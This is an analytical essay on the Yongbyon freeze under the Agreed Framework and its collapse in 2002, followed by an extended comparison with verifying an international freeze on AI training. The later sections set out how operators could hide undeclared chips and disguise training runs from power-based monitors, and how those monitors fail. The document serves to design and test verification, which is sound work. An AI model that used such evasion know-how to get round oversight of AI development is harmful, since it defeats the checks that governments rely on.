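In October 2002, two months after KEDO poured the concrete for the first reactor, American diplomats accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The inspectors at Yongbyon had no mandate to look for such work. Within three months, North Korea had ended the freeze and sent the inspectors home.

### What lay outside the inspectors' mandate

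The freeze covered five named plants, all in the plutonium programme. *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (Carlson 2020), by a former head of Australia's safeguards office who served for 21 years, reports that the two governments also had an unwritten understanding. North Korea would build no other nuclear facilities during the freeze. The IAEA had no way to check this, because it could not search for undeclared sites elsewhere until a significant portion of the reactor project was complete.

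The clause that postponed the accounting for old plutonium therefore also postponed the search for new hidden plants. Inspectors could have looked for an enrichment plant in 2000 without knowing what the reactor operators did in 1989, but they would have needed access around the country, which North Korea had resisted since 1992.

Most enrichment plants use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes in uranium gas. In *The DPRK Enrichment Program*, McGoldrick (2003), a former State Department official, explained that a centrifuge plant is easy to conceal because it has no obvious features for satellites to detect. He pieced together what the US government had said or leaked about North Korea's programme, which had apparently begun in earnest in the late 1990s, during the freeze. North Korea tried to obtain frequency converters, which control centrifuge motors, from Japan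 in 1999, and large quantities of high-grade aluminium in 2000. Washington did not know for sure where the work was taking place.

The enrichment plant was probably years from producing material for a bomb. According to the Nautilus Institute's briefing page *Agreed Framework*, the CIA judged in November 2002 that the plant was at least three years from operating and could eventually supply two or more weapons a year. McGoldrick mentions the possibility of a smaller plant, with about 2,000 centrifuges each doing roughly one separative work unit (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 200 units, so that plant would make some 10 kilograms a year, less than half of the 25 usually allowed for one weapon. The CIA must have expected more or better machines. According to a trade-press report that McGoldrick cites, the CIA based its figure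 on the assumption that North Korea had obtained a complete design for a proven centrifuge from abroad.

### The disputed admission

James Kelly, the US Assistant Secretary of State for East Asia, made the accusation in Pyongyang during talks on 3 to 5 October 2002. North Korean officials first called it a "fabrication", according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Discloses Secret Nuclear Arms Program*. The next day the Americans met Kang Sok Ju, who had signed the Agreed Framework, and later quoted him as saying, "We have a nuclear weapons program and more."

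Washington made the meeting public on 16 October. Three days later Kelly said at a press conference that Kang had admitted to an enrichment programme (Kerr 2002, *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*). In November Kelly told reporters that Kang had made clear that enrichment "was something that North Korea was proceeding with" (transcript, *Kelly Says U.S. Has Not Made Final Decision on N. Korea*, 2002).

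North Korea denied that Kang had admitted anything. As The Korea Times (2007) pointed out, the English version of its 25 October statement said the country was "entitled to possess" nuclear weapons and more powerful ones, while the Korean version said it "was bound to have something more powerful than that". According to the same article, the Americans presented no evidence at the meeting and told Kang only that they had clear information, whereas the first press reports said they had shown him proof. Pacific Forum reported a conversation in which a North Korean said Kang had neither confirmed nor denied a programme and had left Kelly to judge for himself. *Did North Korea Cheat*, an article sceptical of the American intelligence, attributes a similar account to the foreign minister, Paek Nam Sun.

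South Korea's unification minister also questioned what exactly Kang had said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Admission Doesn't Stall Nuclear Talks*. A letter in The Korea Times' *North Korea Has Uranium Enrichment Program* (2010) offers the most plausible reading. It concedes that Kang never specifically said that North Korea had a programme, but maintains that his other statements supported the American conclusion. North Korea's later enrichment plants show that Washington was right to suspect it of wanting a programme, but not how far the work had advanced by 2002 or what Kang meant.

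### From the oil cut-off to the last inspectors

The United States, Japan, South Korea and KEDO concluded that the enrichment programme violated the Agreed Framework, the NPT, the safeguards agreement and the 1991 declaration between the two Koreas. The five plants were still idle at that point. The case that the programme breached the Agreed Framework rested mainly on North Korea's vaguer promise to take steps towards carrying out the 1991 declaration.

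| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2002 | The United States announces that North Korea has acknowledged an enrichment programme |
| 14 November | KEDO suspends fuel oil, starting with the December shipment |
| 29 November | The IAEA's Board demands an explanation of the reported programme |
| 12 December | North Korea tells the IAEA that it is lifting the freeze because of the oil suspension |
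| 21–24 December | North Korea cuts seals and disables cameras at the reactor, fuel pond, fuel plant and Radiochemical Laboratory |
| 27 December | North Korea orders the inspectors out |
| 31 December | The last two inspectors leave |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day |

The letter of 12 December also asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. ElBaradei, its Director General, replied the same day. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), he proposed urgent talks on moving from the freeze to ordinary safeguards, which would have let the plants run under inspection. North Korea answered that the freeze came from its agreement with Washington and that there was nothing to discuss with the IAEA. On 27 December it wrote that the inspectors' mission had "automatically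 come to its end". North Korea had taken this legal position since 1994, and the IAEA could not override it.

The inspectors reported the first broken seals, at the reactor, on 21 December, although a later IAEA chronology dates the start to the 22nd. On the 22nd, North Korea cut every seal at the pond that held the canned fuel. Two days later it had finished cutting the seals at the Radiochemical Laboratory, where they had also protected a small amount of separated plutonium.

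The official responsible for the inspectors recalled in an IAEA article that North Korean staff covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. About a hundred people watched as the equipment came down. The inspectors took home the cut seals and the recordings from 15 cameras. The monitoring had worked as intended, because the IAEA knew of the breach at once and had physical proof of it. But detection was useful only if governments were ready to respond, and the IAEA's Board and the Security Council moved slowly. The Board reported North Korea to the Council on 12 February 2003, and in April the Council expressed its "concern".

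North Korea gave one day's notice of leaving the NPT instead of the required three months. In 1993 it had suspended its first attempt to leave one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and it now claimed that only that day of notice remained. The treaty's members never issued an agreed statement on whether this was valid. The IAEA based its right to inspect on North Korea's safeguards agreement, which lasts only while the country belongs to the NPT. Carlson thinks this agreement lapsed in 2003. He writes that an older agreement covering the research reactor should then have come back into force, but that it has remained dormant.

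### The canned fuel

North Korea did not have to start sending its spent fuel abroad until KEDO began delivering nuclear parts. KEDO had delivered none when the freeze ended, so some 8,000 rods were still in the pond. Wolfsthal estimated that the rods contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for five or six weapons at 5 kilograms each.

With the inspectors gone, other governments had to monitor the fuel from a distance. American officials told Wolfsthal in January 2003 that they were confident they would detect the start of reprocessing. That April a North Korean general, Ri Gun, told Kelly that his country had reprocessed enough plutonium for many more bombs, but American and South Korean intelligence agencies disputed that Yongbyon was reprocessing at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *First U.S., N. Korea Talks End in Confusion*.

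North Korea later said that it had reprocessed all the fuel in a single campaign from January to June 2003. In January 2004 it showed the pond to American visitors, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the rods were gone. If the claimed dates are right, the campaign took about six months, which was the slowest case in Wolfsthal's forecast for emptying the cans.

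No inspector has measured how much plutonium North Korea recovered. The amount could not exceed what was in the rods, and reprocessing always loses a little. Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, estimated that North Korea had no weapons at the end of the Clinton administration and enough material for four to six by the end of the Bush administration in 2008, after one nuclear test. That is consistent with North Korea having recovered most of the plutonium in the cans, although the restarted reactor had made some more by then. They put the total stock in December 2020 at 25 to 48 kilograms, but that includes later production and leaves out what North Korea used in tests, so it is not a measure of how much was recovered in 2003.

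Emptying the cans also meant that inspectors could no longer measure the plutonium left in the 1994 fuel, one of the two quantities they needed for the postponed accounting. The other was the total the reactor had produced, and some evidence of that may survive in its graphite. Neutrons alter traces of other elements in the graphite blocks, so samples can show how much radiation the blocks have received since the reactor first started, and from that roughly how much plutonium the reactor has made. Wolfsthal reported that restarting the reactor would complicate this method, though some experts thought it would still be possible.

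### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

Wolfsthal's planning figures are 6 kilograms of plutonium a year for the 5 MW(e) reactor, 56 for the 50 MW(e) and 220 for the 200 MW(e). Without the freeze, the 5 MW(e) reactor alone would have made 48 kilograms over the eight years from late 1994 to late 2002.

The reactor's earlier performance suggests a lower number. Albright estimated that the rods North Korea unloaded in 1994, after the reactor had operated for eight years, held about 25 kilograms of plutonium. If these rods were the original core, the reactor had averaged about 3 kilograms a year. If the operators had replaced half the core or more in 1989, the removed fuel would add 7 to 14 kilograms and raise the average to 4 to 5 kilograms a year.

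The larger sums depend on when North Korea would have finished the 50 MW(e) reactor. Estimates ranged from 1995 to several years later. The table's high case assumes the reactor starts at the beginning of 1998, and the low case assumes it starts at the beginning of 2000 with half the planned output.

| Scenario | Calculation | Plutonium by the end of 2002 | Weapons, at 5 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
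| Small reactor at the planning rate | 8 × 6 | 48 kg | 9 |
| Small reactor at about its earlier rate | 8 × 3 | 24 kg | 4 |
| Both reactors, high case | 48 + (5 × 56) | 328 kg | 65 |
| Both reactors, low case | 24 + (3 × 28) | 108 kg | 21 |

Even the low case may be too high, because North Korea would have had to find the missing graphite, make a full load of fuel for the new reactor and complete the second line at the Radiochemical Laboratory during the famine and economic collapse of the 1990s. Some of the plutonium would also still have been inside the reactors or in cooling fuel at the end of 2002, and so not yet available for weapons. The planning figures are uncertain too. GAO estimated that the two large reactors would together produce about 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, while Wolfsthal put the figure at 276. The table leaves out the 200 MW(e) reactor, which may have been meant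 for electricity, but a single year at its planned output would have added 220 kilograms.

The freeze's most lasting effect was on the unfinished reactors. In December 2002 North Korea announced that it would resume building them, but it did not. According to Carlson, inspectors who returned for the shutdown of 2007 to 2009 confirmed that no construction had taken place since 2002. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) reports that work has never restarted. The agency does not explain why. Eight years of neglect may have ruined the buildings, or North Korea may have decided that enrichment was a cheaper and safer investment.

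### What it cost and what it left behind

KEDO was due to deliver 3.65 million tons of oil by October 2002. GAO's figures imply that the oil for 1996 cost around $67 million, or about $134 a ton at the agreed 500,000 tons a year. At that price the whole amount would have cost about $490 million, though the actual cost depended on later oil prices. Construction cost more than the oil, but probably less than the nearly $2 billion Gallucci had forecast, because KEDO stopped before the buildings were complete. South Korea and Japan, the main funders, did not get a working reactor or an accounting of North Korea's nuclear material.

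The other large drawback was the fuel left in the pond. North Korea may have obtained as much plutonium from it in about six months as the small reactor would have made in eight years at its earlier rate. The freeze still delayed this, because North Korea could otherwise have begun reprocessing the same rods in 1994 and gone on to make more fuel.

The result is harder to judge because it is not known how much plutonium North Korea produced before 1994. Wolfsthal allowed for another 5 to 10 kilograms from that period. Some intelligence analysts believed, on the basis of that plutonium, that North Korea might already have one or two weapons. Hecker and Serbin counted no weapons in 2000. *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point*, a commentary published by the Berggruen Institute, likewise gives North Korea no weapons and "less than a few kilograms" of plutonium in 2002. Because the accounting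 never took place, it remains unclear whether the freeze kept North Korea from building its first bomb or only from building more.

### Defenders and critics

While the freeze was still holding, the book *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle* credited it with denying North Korea a large supply of separated plutonium and sparing the allies costly military steps (reviewed in The Japan Times, *Past obscures Korea's nuclear future*, 2001). That judgement holds for the eight years of the freeze, given the scale of the unfinished reactors.

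Defenders and critics disagree more about how the agreement ended. In *Hinge Points*, Hecker and Serbin reject the conventional view that American diplomacy was honest and failed because of North Korea's repeated violations. Hecker faults the Bush administration for abandoning the deal without weighing the technical risks. The Berggruen commentary similarly argues that Washington should have fixed the agreement's flaws instead of dealing it a "fatal blow".

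The timing supports them. In late 2002 the enrichment plant was at least three years from operating, by the CIA's own estimate, while the plutonium in the pond was only months from use. Cutting off the oil removed the restraint on the plutonium, which was the nearer danger. But if the oil had continued, the United States would have been paying for a freeze while North Korea built a replacement for the frozen plants, and North Korea had not answered the IAEA's requests for an explanation. McGoldrick describes a possible way out. North Korea had said that "everything will be negotiable", including inspections of the enrichment work, but it wanted a non-aggression treaty and diplomatic recognition. Washington refused to discuss these until the weapons programme was dismantled, and nobody tested whether Pyongyang would have accepted less.

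Carlson, the most direct recent critic, writes that the monitoring "cannot be considered an adequate model for any new freeze", because the agreement did not specifically address undeclared enrichment and reprocessing plants and "collapsed on this very issue". He still recommends beginning with a freeze, but a broader one in which North Korea would declare all its enrichment and reprocessing plants at the outset. He accepts that a full accounting, including the material in its weapons programme, would have to wait for later stages.

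### Where the accounting stands

The IAEA said in August 2024 that it still could not verify the correctness and completeness of North Korea's declarations. It has had no inspectors in the country since April 2009. Its report of 28 August 2026 relied on satellite images and open sources such as state-media photographs, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. Such sources can show a new building, but not how much plutonium a plant separated in 1989.

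The evidence for that period has continued to change. In March 2023 the IAEA saw that North Korea had removed the soil and vegetation over a waste store north of the Radiochemical Laboratory, exposing the tanks beneath. This may be the buried site that Blix asked to inspect in 1993, though the 2024 report does not identify it as such. The American broadcaster VOA (2026) reported in Korean that the laboratory had apparently reprocessed another load of fuel between January and September 2025, and that the small reactor was in its seventh operating cycle. Each reprocessing campaign can add new waste to the old. That September, the European Union's member states again called on North Korea to return to compliance with its safeguards agreement (*EU Statement on Agenda item 6*, 2026). North Korea's mission in Vienna said in 2025 that the IAEA has "no legal right" to interfere.

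Enrichment has grown fastest. The August report identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), and signs that an annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had begun operating in January. By late October North Korea had also finished the exterior of an extension to the original Yongbyon plant, according to *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (The Korea Times, 2026). In April Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current Director General, put the arsenal at "a few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026).

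Hecker and Serbin estimate that in December 2020 North Korea had 650 to 900 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, with high uncertainty, and 25 to 48 kilograms of plutonium. At 25 kilograms of uranium or 5 of plutonium per weapon, that is roughly enough for 26 to 36 uranium weapons and 5 to 9 plutonium weapons. The 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium that North Korea may have removed from the reactor in 1989 would now change the total by one or two weapons.

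## What inspectors would need to count before an AI freeze

The inspectors at Yongbyon could confirm that five plants stayed idle without knowing how much plutonium those plants had already made. Negotiators of an AI freeze might hope to do the same with past training, because accounting for everything that companies and governments have trained so far would be slow and intrusive. Whether they could depends on what they freeze and what inspectors must know before they can check it.

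### What a freeze could cover

Developers train an AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model for users, called inference, needs similar chips but does not change the weights. Models become more capable when developers use more computing for training and when they find better methods. A freeze could restrict training computing, the search for better methods, or the supply of chips.

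In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose doing all three. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough to sign in 2025.

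The draft measures training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and sets these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| New model, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Any model, below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

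For comparison, the authors estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban's threshold would therefore be below the compute used to train models already in use, though people could keep using them.

The draft also bars anyone from keeping a group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that can do 989 trillion (nearly 10¹⁵) FLOP a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 percent of that speed, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit on unmonitored chips helps enforce the limit on training. The authors call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

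They would restrict research because the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, a fixed limit on FLOP would allow more capable models every year. They would check on research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, which they think is workable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

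A full accounting, comparable to the one that North Korea put off, would cover the history behind each of these restrictions.

| What a freeze would restrict | What an accounting would cover |
|---|---|
| Large training runs | Past runs, with their size, date, data and resulting model |
| Existing chips | The number, type, owner and location of chips already made |
| New chips | What factories have produced and who bought it |
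| Existing models | Which models exist and who holds copies of their weights |
| Research | Which methods developers have found, including unpublished ones |

Inspectors would need some of this history to apply the draft's own rules. The limit on further training of an old model is ten times lower than the limit on training a new one, so inspectors would need a list of old models to know which limit applied.

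### What parties would have to declare

Under the MIRI draft, the coalition would locate existing chips as part of the halt, using mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, power monitoring, short-notice inspections and intelligence agencies. Developers would seek approval before starting medium-sized training runs. The paper also describes a staged route that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures and works up to the full halt, so some disclosure would come before the limits.

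*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines how states could check any rule on AI work that occupies thousands of chips for months, whether or not that rule is a freeze. For example, a rule might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it widely. Parties would declare what they had used their chips for, including the models, data and code involved, preferably by technical means that keep the contents confidential.

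Inspectors would then have two tasks. They would check that the declared work was as described, and they would check that there was no undeclared work, either at known data centres or at hidden ones. These are the same tests of correctness and completeness that the IAEA applied to North Korea's initial report. The authors propose six "layers" of verification, meaning six largely independent sources of evidence:

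- security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips do;
- network taps, which read the data passing between chips;
- sensors outside the chips, which measure things like power use;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

According to the paper, each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. The last three need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Violators could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. For example, nobody has yet shown how to confirm from network data that a group of chips ran only the work its owner declared.

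### Why the chip count belongs to the freeze

In the comparison with Yongbyon, chips correspond to reactors because they do the work that a freeze is meant to stop, and trained models correspond to plutonium because they are the product of that work. The IAEA could leave the plutonium uncounted because it knew which plants could make more. Those plants were few, large and impossible to move, and inspectors could watch every one.

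Chips are small and numerous, and their owners can move them. The total training work done after a halt can be written as

$$W = W_{\text{monitored}} + W_{\text{hidden}}, \qquad W_{\text{hidden}} = N \times s \times u \times t$$

where *N* is the number of chips that inspectors do not know about, *s* is the peak speed of each chip, *u* is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and *t* is how long they run. Inspectors can measure the first term at the sites they visit. They can't measure the second term at all, and can only limit it by showing that *N* is small. That requires a baseline inventory of chips, which has to be nearly complete when the halt begins.

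North Korea's freeze had a weaker version of the same problem, with uncounted graphite blocks and enrichment work outside the five listed plants. An AI freeze would have this problem from the first day, because any chips that inspectors had not counted would go unmonitored, like a plant missing from the list.

Scher and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They argue that existing chips matter even if factories will soon have made many more, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They also reject relying on voluntary declarations, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

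### What 50,000 missing chips could do

Suppose that a party to a freeze leaves 50,000 chips out of its declaration. Each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, about that of an H100, and the group achieves 40 percent of its peak. Together the chips do

$$50{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 2 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

Dividing a training limit by this rate gives the time the hidden chips would take to reach it.

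| Amount of training | Significance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins in the MIRI draft | About 8 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Limit for further training of old models | About 1.4 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit for new models | About 14 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Level at which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports | About 58 days |

The 40 percent figure is an assumption, and a real run would lose time to faults and preparation. Even if the chips were ten times slower, they would pass the MIRI limit in less than six days. Hidden chips are therefore a more urgent problem than North Korea's hidden plutonium was. Several kilograms of undeclared plutonium from 1989 would not have grown by 1999 or shown that the reactor was running, whereas undeclared chips can be used to break the freeze on any day.

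### How many chips nobody has located

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed eight proposals for verifying limits on AI to find where verification would fail first. Their paper, *How to Catch a GPU*, divides the task into three parts: preventing violations on monitored chips, ensuring that new chips are monitored, and finding undeclared existing chips. They judge the third part the most likely to become impossible as violations require less computing.

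Their figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. It could place only 15 percent of all the chips, about 3 million, at particular data centres.

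These figures do not show that anyone is hiding millions of chips, because Epoch worked from public sources and looked only for large sites. Governments could demand far more information, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the unattributed chips. But the 50,000 chips in the example are 0.25 percent of the 20.2 million, so an inventory that was 99.7 percent complete could still miss them all.

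The missing chips would be hard to find by looking for buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which stands out on a small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program searching satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but none of the four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container. Small data centres are also hard to spot in electricity records, because many ordinary businesses use as much power.

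All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, the authors say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be hard to conceal. They base the 10-megawatt figure on a single public study and note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

### Whether an imperfect count would do

No inventory of 20 million objects will be exact, so it matters how many missing chips a freeze could tolerate. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the number of hidden chips that would reach a training limit *L* in a time *t*:

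$$N = \frac{L}{s \times u \times t}$$

The table uses the same chips as before, running at 40 percent of peak speed. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that set a limit. MIRI's limit is the lowest, another proposal's is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other two are 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Training limit | Hidden chips needed to reach it in 30 days | Hidden chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 960 | About 80 |
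| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 9,600 | About 790 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 960,000 | About 79,000 |

A stricter freeze would require a more complete count of chips. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator would need a very large site, so inspectors could accept an inventory that missed a few thousand chips. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, 80 chips running for a year would be enough to break it, and no method that Koopmanschap and Barten examined could reliably find a site that small.

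The higher limits would soon become harder to monitor if AI methods kept improving at the historical rate. After three years, developers would need only 1/27 as much computing to reach the same capability. To keep blocking the same models, governments would have to lower a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP to about 4 × 10²⁵, and the number of chips needed to reach the limit in a year would fall from 79,000 to about 2,900. These improvements are the best argument for MIRI's restrictions on research, although research is the hardest of its targets to inspect.

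Production records offer another way to estimate what is missing. If inspectors know how many chips manufacturers have made, they can subtract the ones they have seen:

$$N_{\text{hidden}} = N_{\text{made}} - N_{\text{declared}} - N_{\text{scrapped}}$$

This resembles the subtraction the IAEA wanted to do with North Korea's plutonium, but with better evidence. North Korea held all the records of its production, while a few outside companies hold the records for most chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could use this concentration to track every new chip or, as a last resort, halt production. Inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips only once, at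 the start of the agreement, because no new ones could be added.

As at Yongbyon, however, a small error in a large total leaves a large error in the difference. If the records of 20.2 million chips were off by 1 percent, the result would be uncertain by about 200,000 chips, four times the 50,000 in the example. The records would also have to account for chips that broke down or changed hands several times. Production records could therefore rule out a million hidden chips, but probably not 50,000.

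Baker and colleagues put more weight on combining methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies each have a 70 percent chance of exposing a hidden site. If the three methods are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 percent. A large site also needs builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk.

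This argument is weaker for hidden chips than for declared ones. Inspectors can attach network taps and sensors only to chips they have found, and many existing chips lack security features that inspectors could trust. That leaves mainly the layers that depend on people, and these can fail together because a government that can keep its staff from talking to journalists can probably also prepare them for interviews. With several layers, inspectors can tolerate missing some chips, especially when the limit is high, but they still need an inventory.

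### Telling what declared chips are doing

After inspectors find the chips, they still have to tell permitted work from prohibited work. Switching the chips off would make this unnecessary, but the MIRI draft aims to let people keep using existing models. Three papers from late 2026 tested whether electrical measurements could distinguish the two kinds of work without relying on the owner's software.

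Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in the power supply of a whole data centre. The chips in a large training run calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Inference produces no such cycle, because users' requests arrive at random and the mix of requests keeps changing.

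The beat of a real run drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. They simulated five-minute power recordings in which 90 percent of the load was either one large training run or inference, and the rest was small training jobs. With the false-alarm rate set at 1 percent, the method detected 96 to 100 percent of the large training runs, depending on how much the beat drifted. The detection rate of a simpler test that looked for a fixed beat fell from 98 percent to 23 percent with moderate drift.

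The equipment could be modest. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When it took only one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

The paper also simulates eight ways an operator might disguise the beat. Only one, an extreme variation in the training schedule, worked well. Its most effective form hid 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87 percent of the runs that used it. In a small experiment with a real model, training disguised this way needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. Another form needed 267 percent more, and the monitor caught every run that used it within six hours.

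These results are promising but rest on simulated power data. The training part of the model uses published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. Other machinery with a regular cycle could set off false alarms, and on-site energy storage could smooth out the power cycle that the method looks for. The method detects whether training is happening but does not measure how much. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would need to know both, because smaller training runs would be legal.

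The same three authors studied the question of quantity in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). Every operation uses energy, so a power meter should limit how much work a chip could have done. The total energy that a meter records over a period is

$$E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0$$

where *C*<sub>d</sub> and *C*<sub>h</sub> are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, *r*<sub>d</sub> and *r*<sub>h</sub> are the energy that each kind of operation uses, and *E*<sub>0</sub> is the energy the chip uses regardless of its work. Inspectors see only *E*. The energy per operation depends on the data, the precision of the numbers and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. A chip doing a little expensive work can therefore draw the same power as one doing a lot of cheap work.

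The authors measured the range of these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips, an older model than the H100. They then calculated an upper limit on the hidden work that a power reading could not rule out, as a share of what the chip could have done in the same period. The limit fell as inspectors learned or assumed more. The authors read the energy from the chips' built-in counters, but inspectors would need a separate meter on the power supply, which would give a looser limit.

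| What inspectors know or assume, adding one item at a time | Largest hidden work they cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran, at the declared numerical precision | 1.16 |
| Its energy cost, from running it again themselves at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work resembles two AI workloads that the authors measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was active for the whole period | 0.059 |

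The first figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. It is a worst case that real operators may not be able to reach. But the paper also reports tests on pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, and in these the hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity. Power readings alone are therefore a weak limit. The large improvement in the second row requires inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, and the paper reports that no method for confirming that speed is ready to use.

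Even in the best case, a large site could hide a lot of computation. If the figure of 0.059 held for 100,000 chips, each running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the hidden work could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. This is a rough illustration, since the figure comes from measurements of single chips and the paper gives no limit for a whole data centre.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes an approach closer to the seals at Yongbyon, which also revealed departures from a recorded state. Inspectors would record the electric current a chip draws during permitted work, and later raise an alarm whenever the current looked different. They would not need examples of every kind of prohibited work. Two earlier systems that learned from such examples identified training with 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but did much worse against some disguises that were missing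 from those examples, with detection falling to 43 percent in one case.

Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran training, ran inference or sat idle. He fitted a statistical model only to recordings of the permitted activities, inference and idling. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second segments that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

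The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. On this evidence, a monitor could raise up to six false alarms an hour during inference.

The method depends on the reference recordings, and Kimpson tested what happens when they are wrong. When the recordings left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the chip was idle, which inspectors would notice. A more dangerous failure came when a type of work was used to set the alarm threshold but left out of the model of normal behaviour. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work. Prohibited training in the reference recordings could also make the monitor miss violations without any sign of failure, and an operator might include it deliberately.

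Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made and be sure that no training was under way. They would need recordings from several days, because a monitor based on one day's recordings wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of inference on other days. They would then need to test the monitor with work they knew was prohibited. When Kimpson gave ordinary training to the monitor that had missed every episode, it flagged only 0.17 percent of the segments, so this simple test would have exposed the fault. But a monitor based on contaminated recordings could also catch ordinary training and miss disguised training, so the test work has to resemble what an operator might hide.

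An alarm would show only that a chip was doing something its owner had not declared. Kimpson compares this to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. He tested one chip running one small model, and the disguises he tried did not adapt to his detector. A company that serves many models would have to declare every type of work, and inspectors would need a witnessed recording of each type before relying on the monitor.

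## Which checks on past AI work could be postponed

Chip inventories and power meters would show inspectors what AI developers do after a halt begins. They would reveal little about the years before it, such as which models developers trained, which methods they kept secret and which accidents they had. In 1994 the negotiators in Geneva left the matching question about plutonium for later. The case for doing the same with AI rests on five premises:

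1. Inspectors can check the freeze without the postponed facts.
2. The evidence will still exist, unaltered, when the accounting begins.
3. Nothing that a party hides gives it a decisive advantage during the wait.
4. When the accounting falls due, the other parties still have something to offer or withhold in return for it.
5. If the agreement fails, the other parties have time to respond.

In North Korea, inspectors could check that the plants stayed idle without knowing the plutonium total, and the amount in dispute was small. The other premises for postponing the accounting proved weak. Some of the evidence decayed, the reactor parts were due too late to work as an incentive, and the fuel left in the pond meant other governments had only months to respond.

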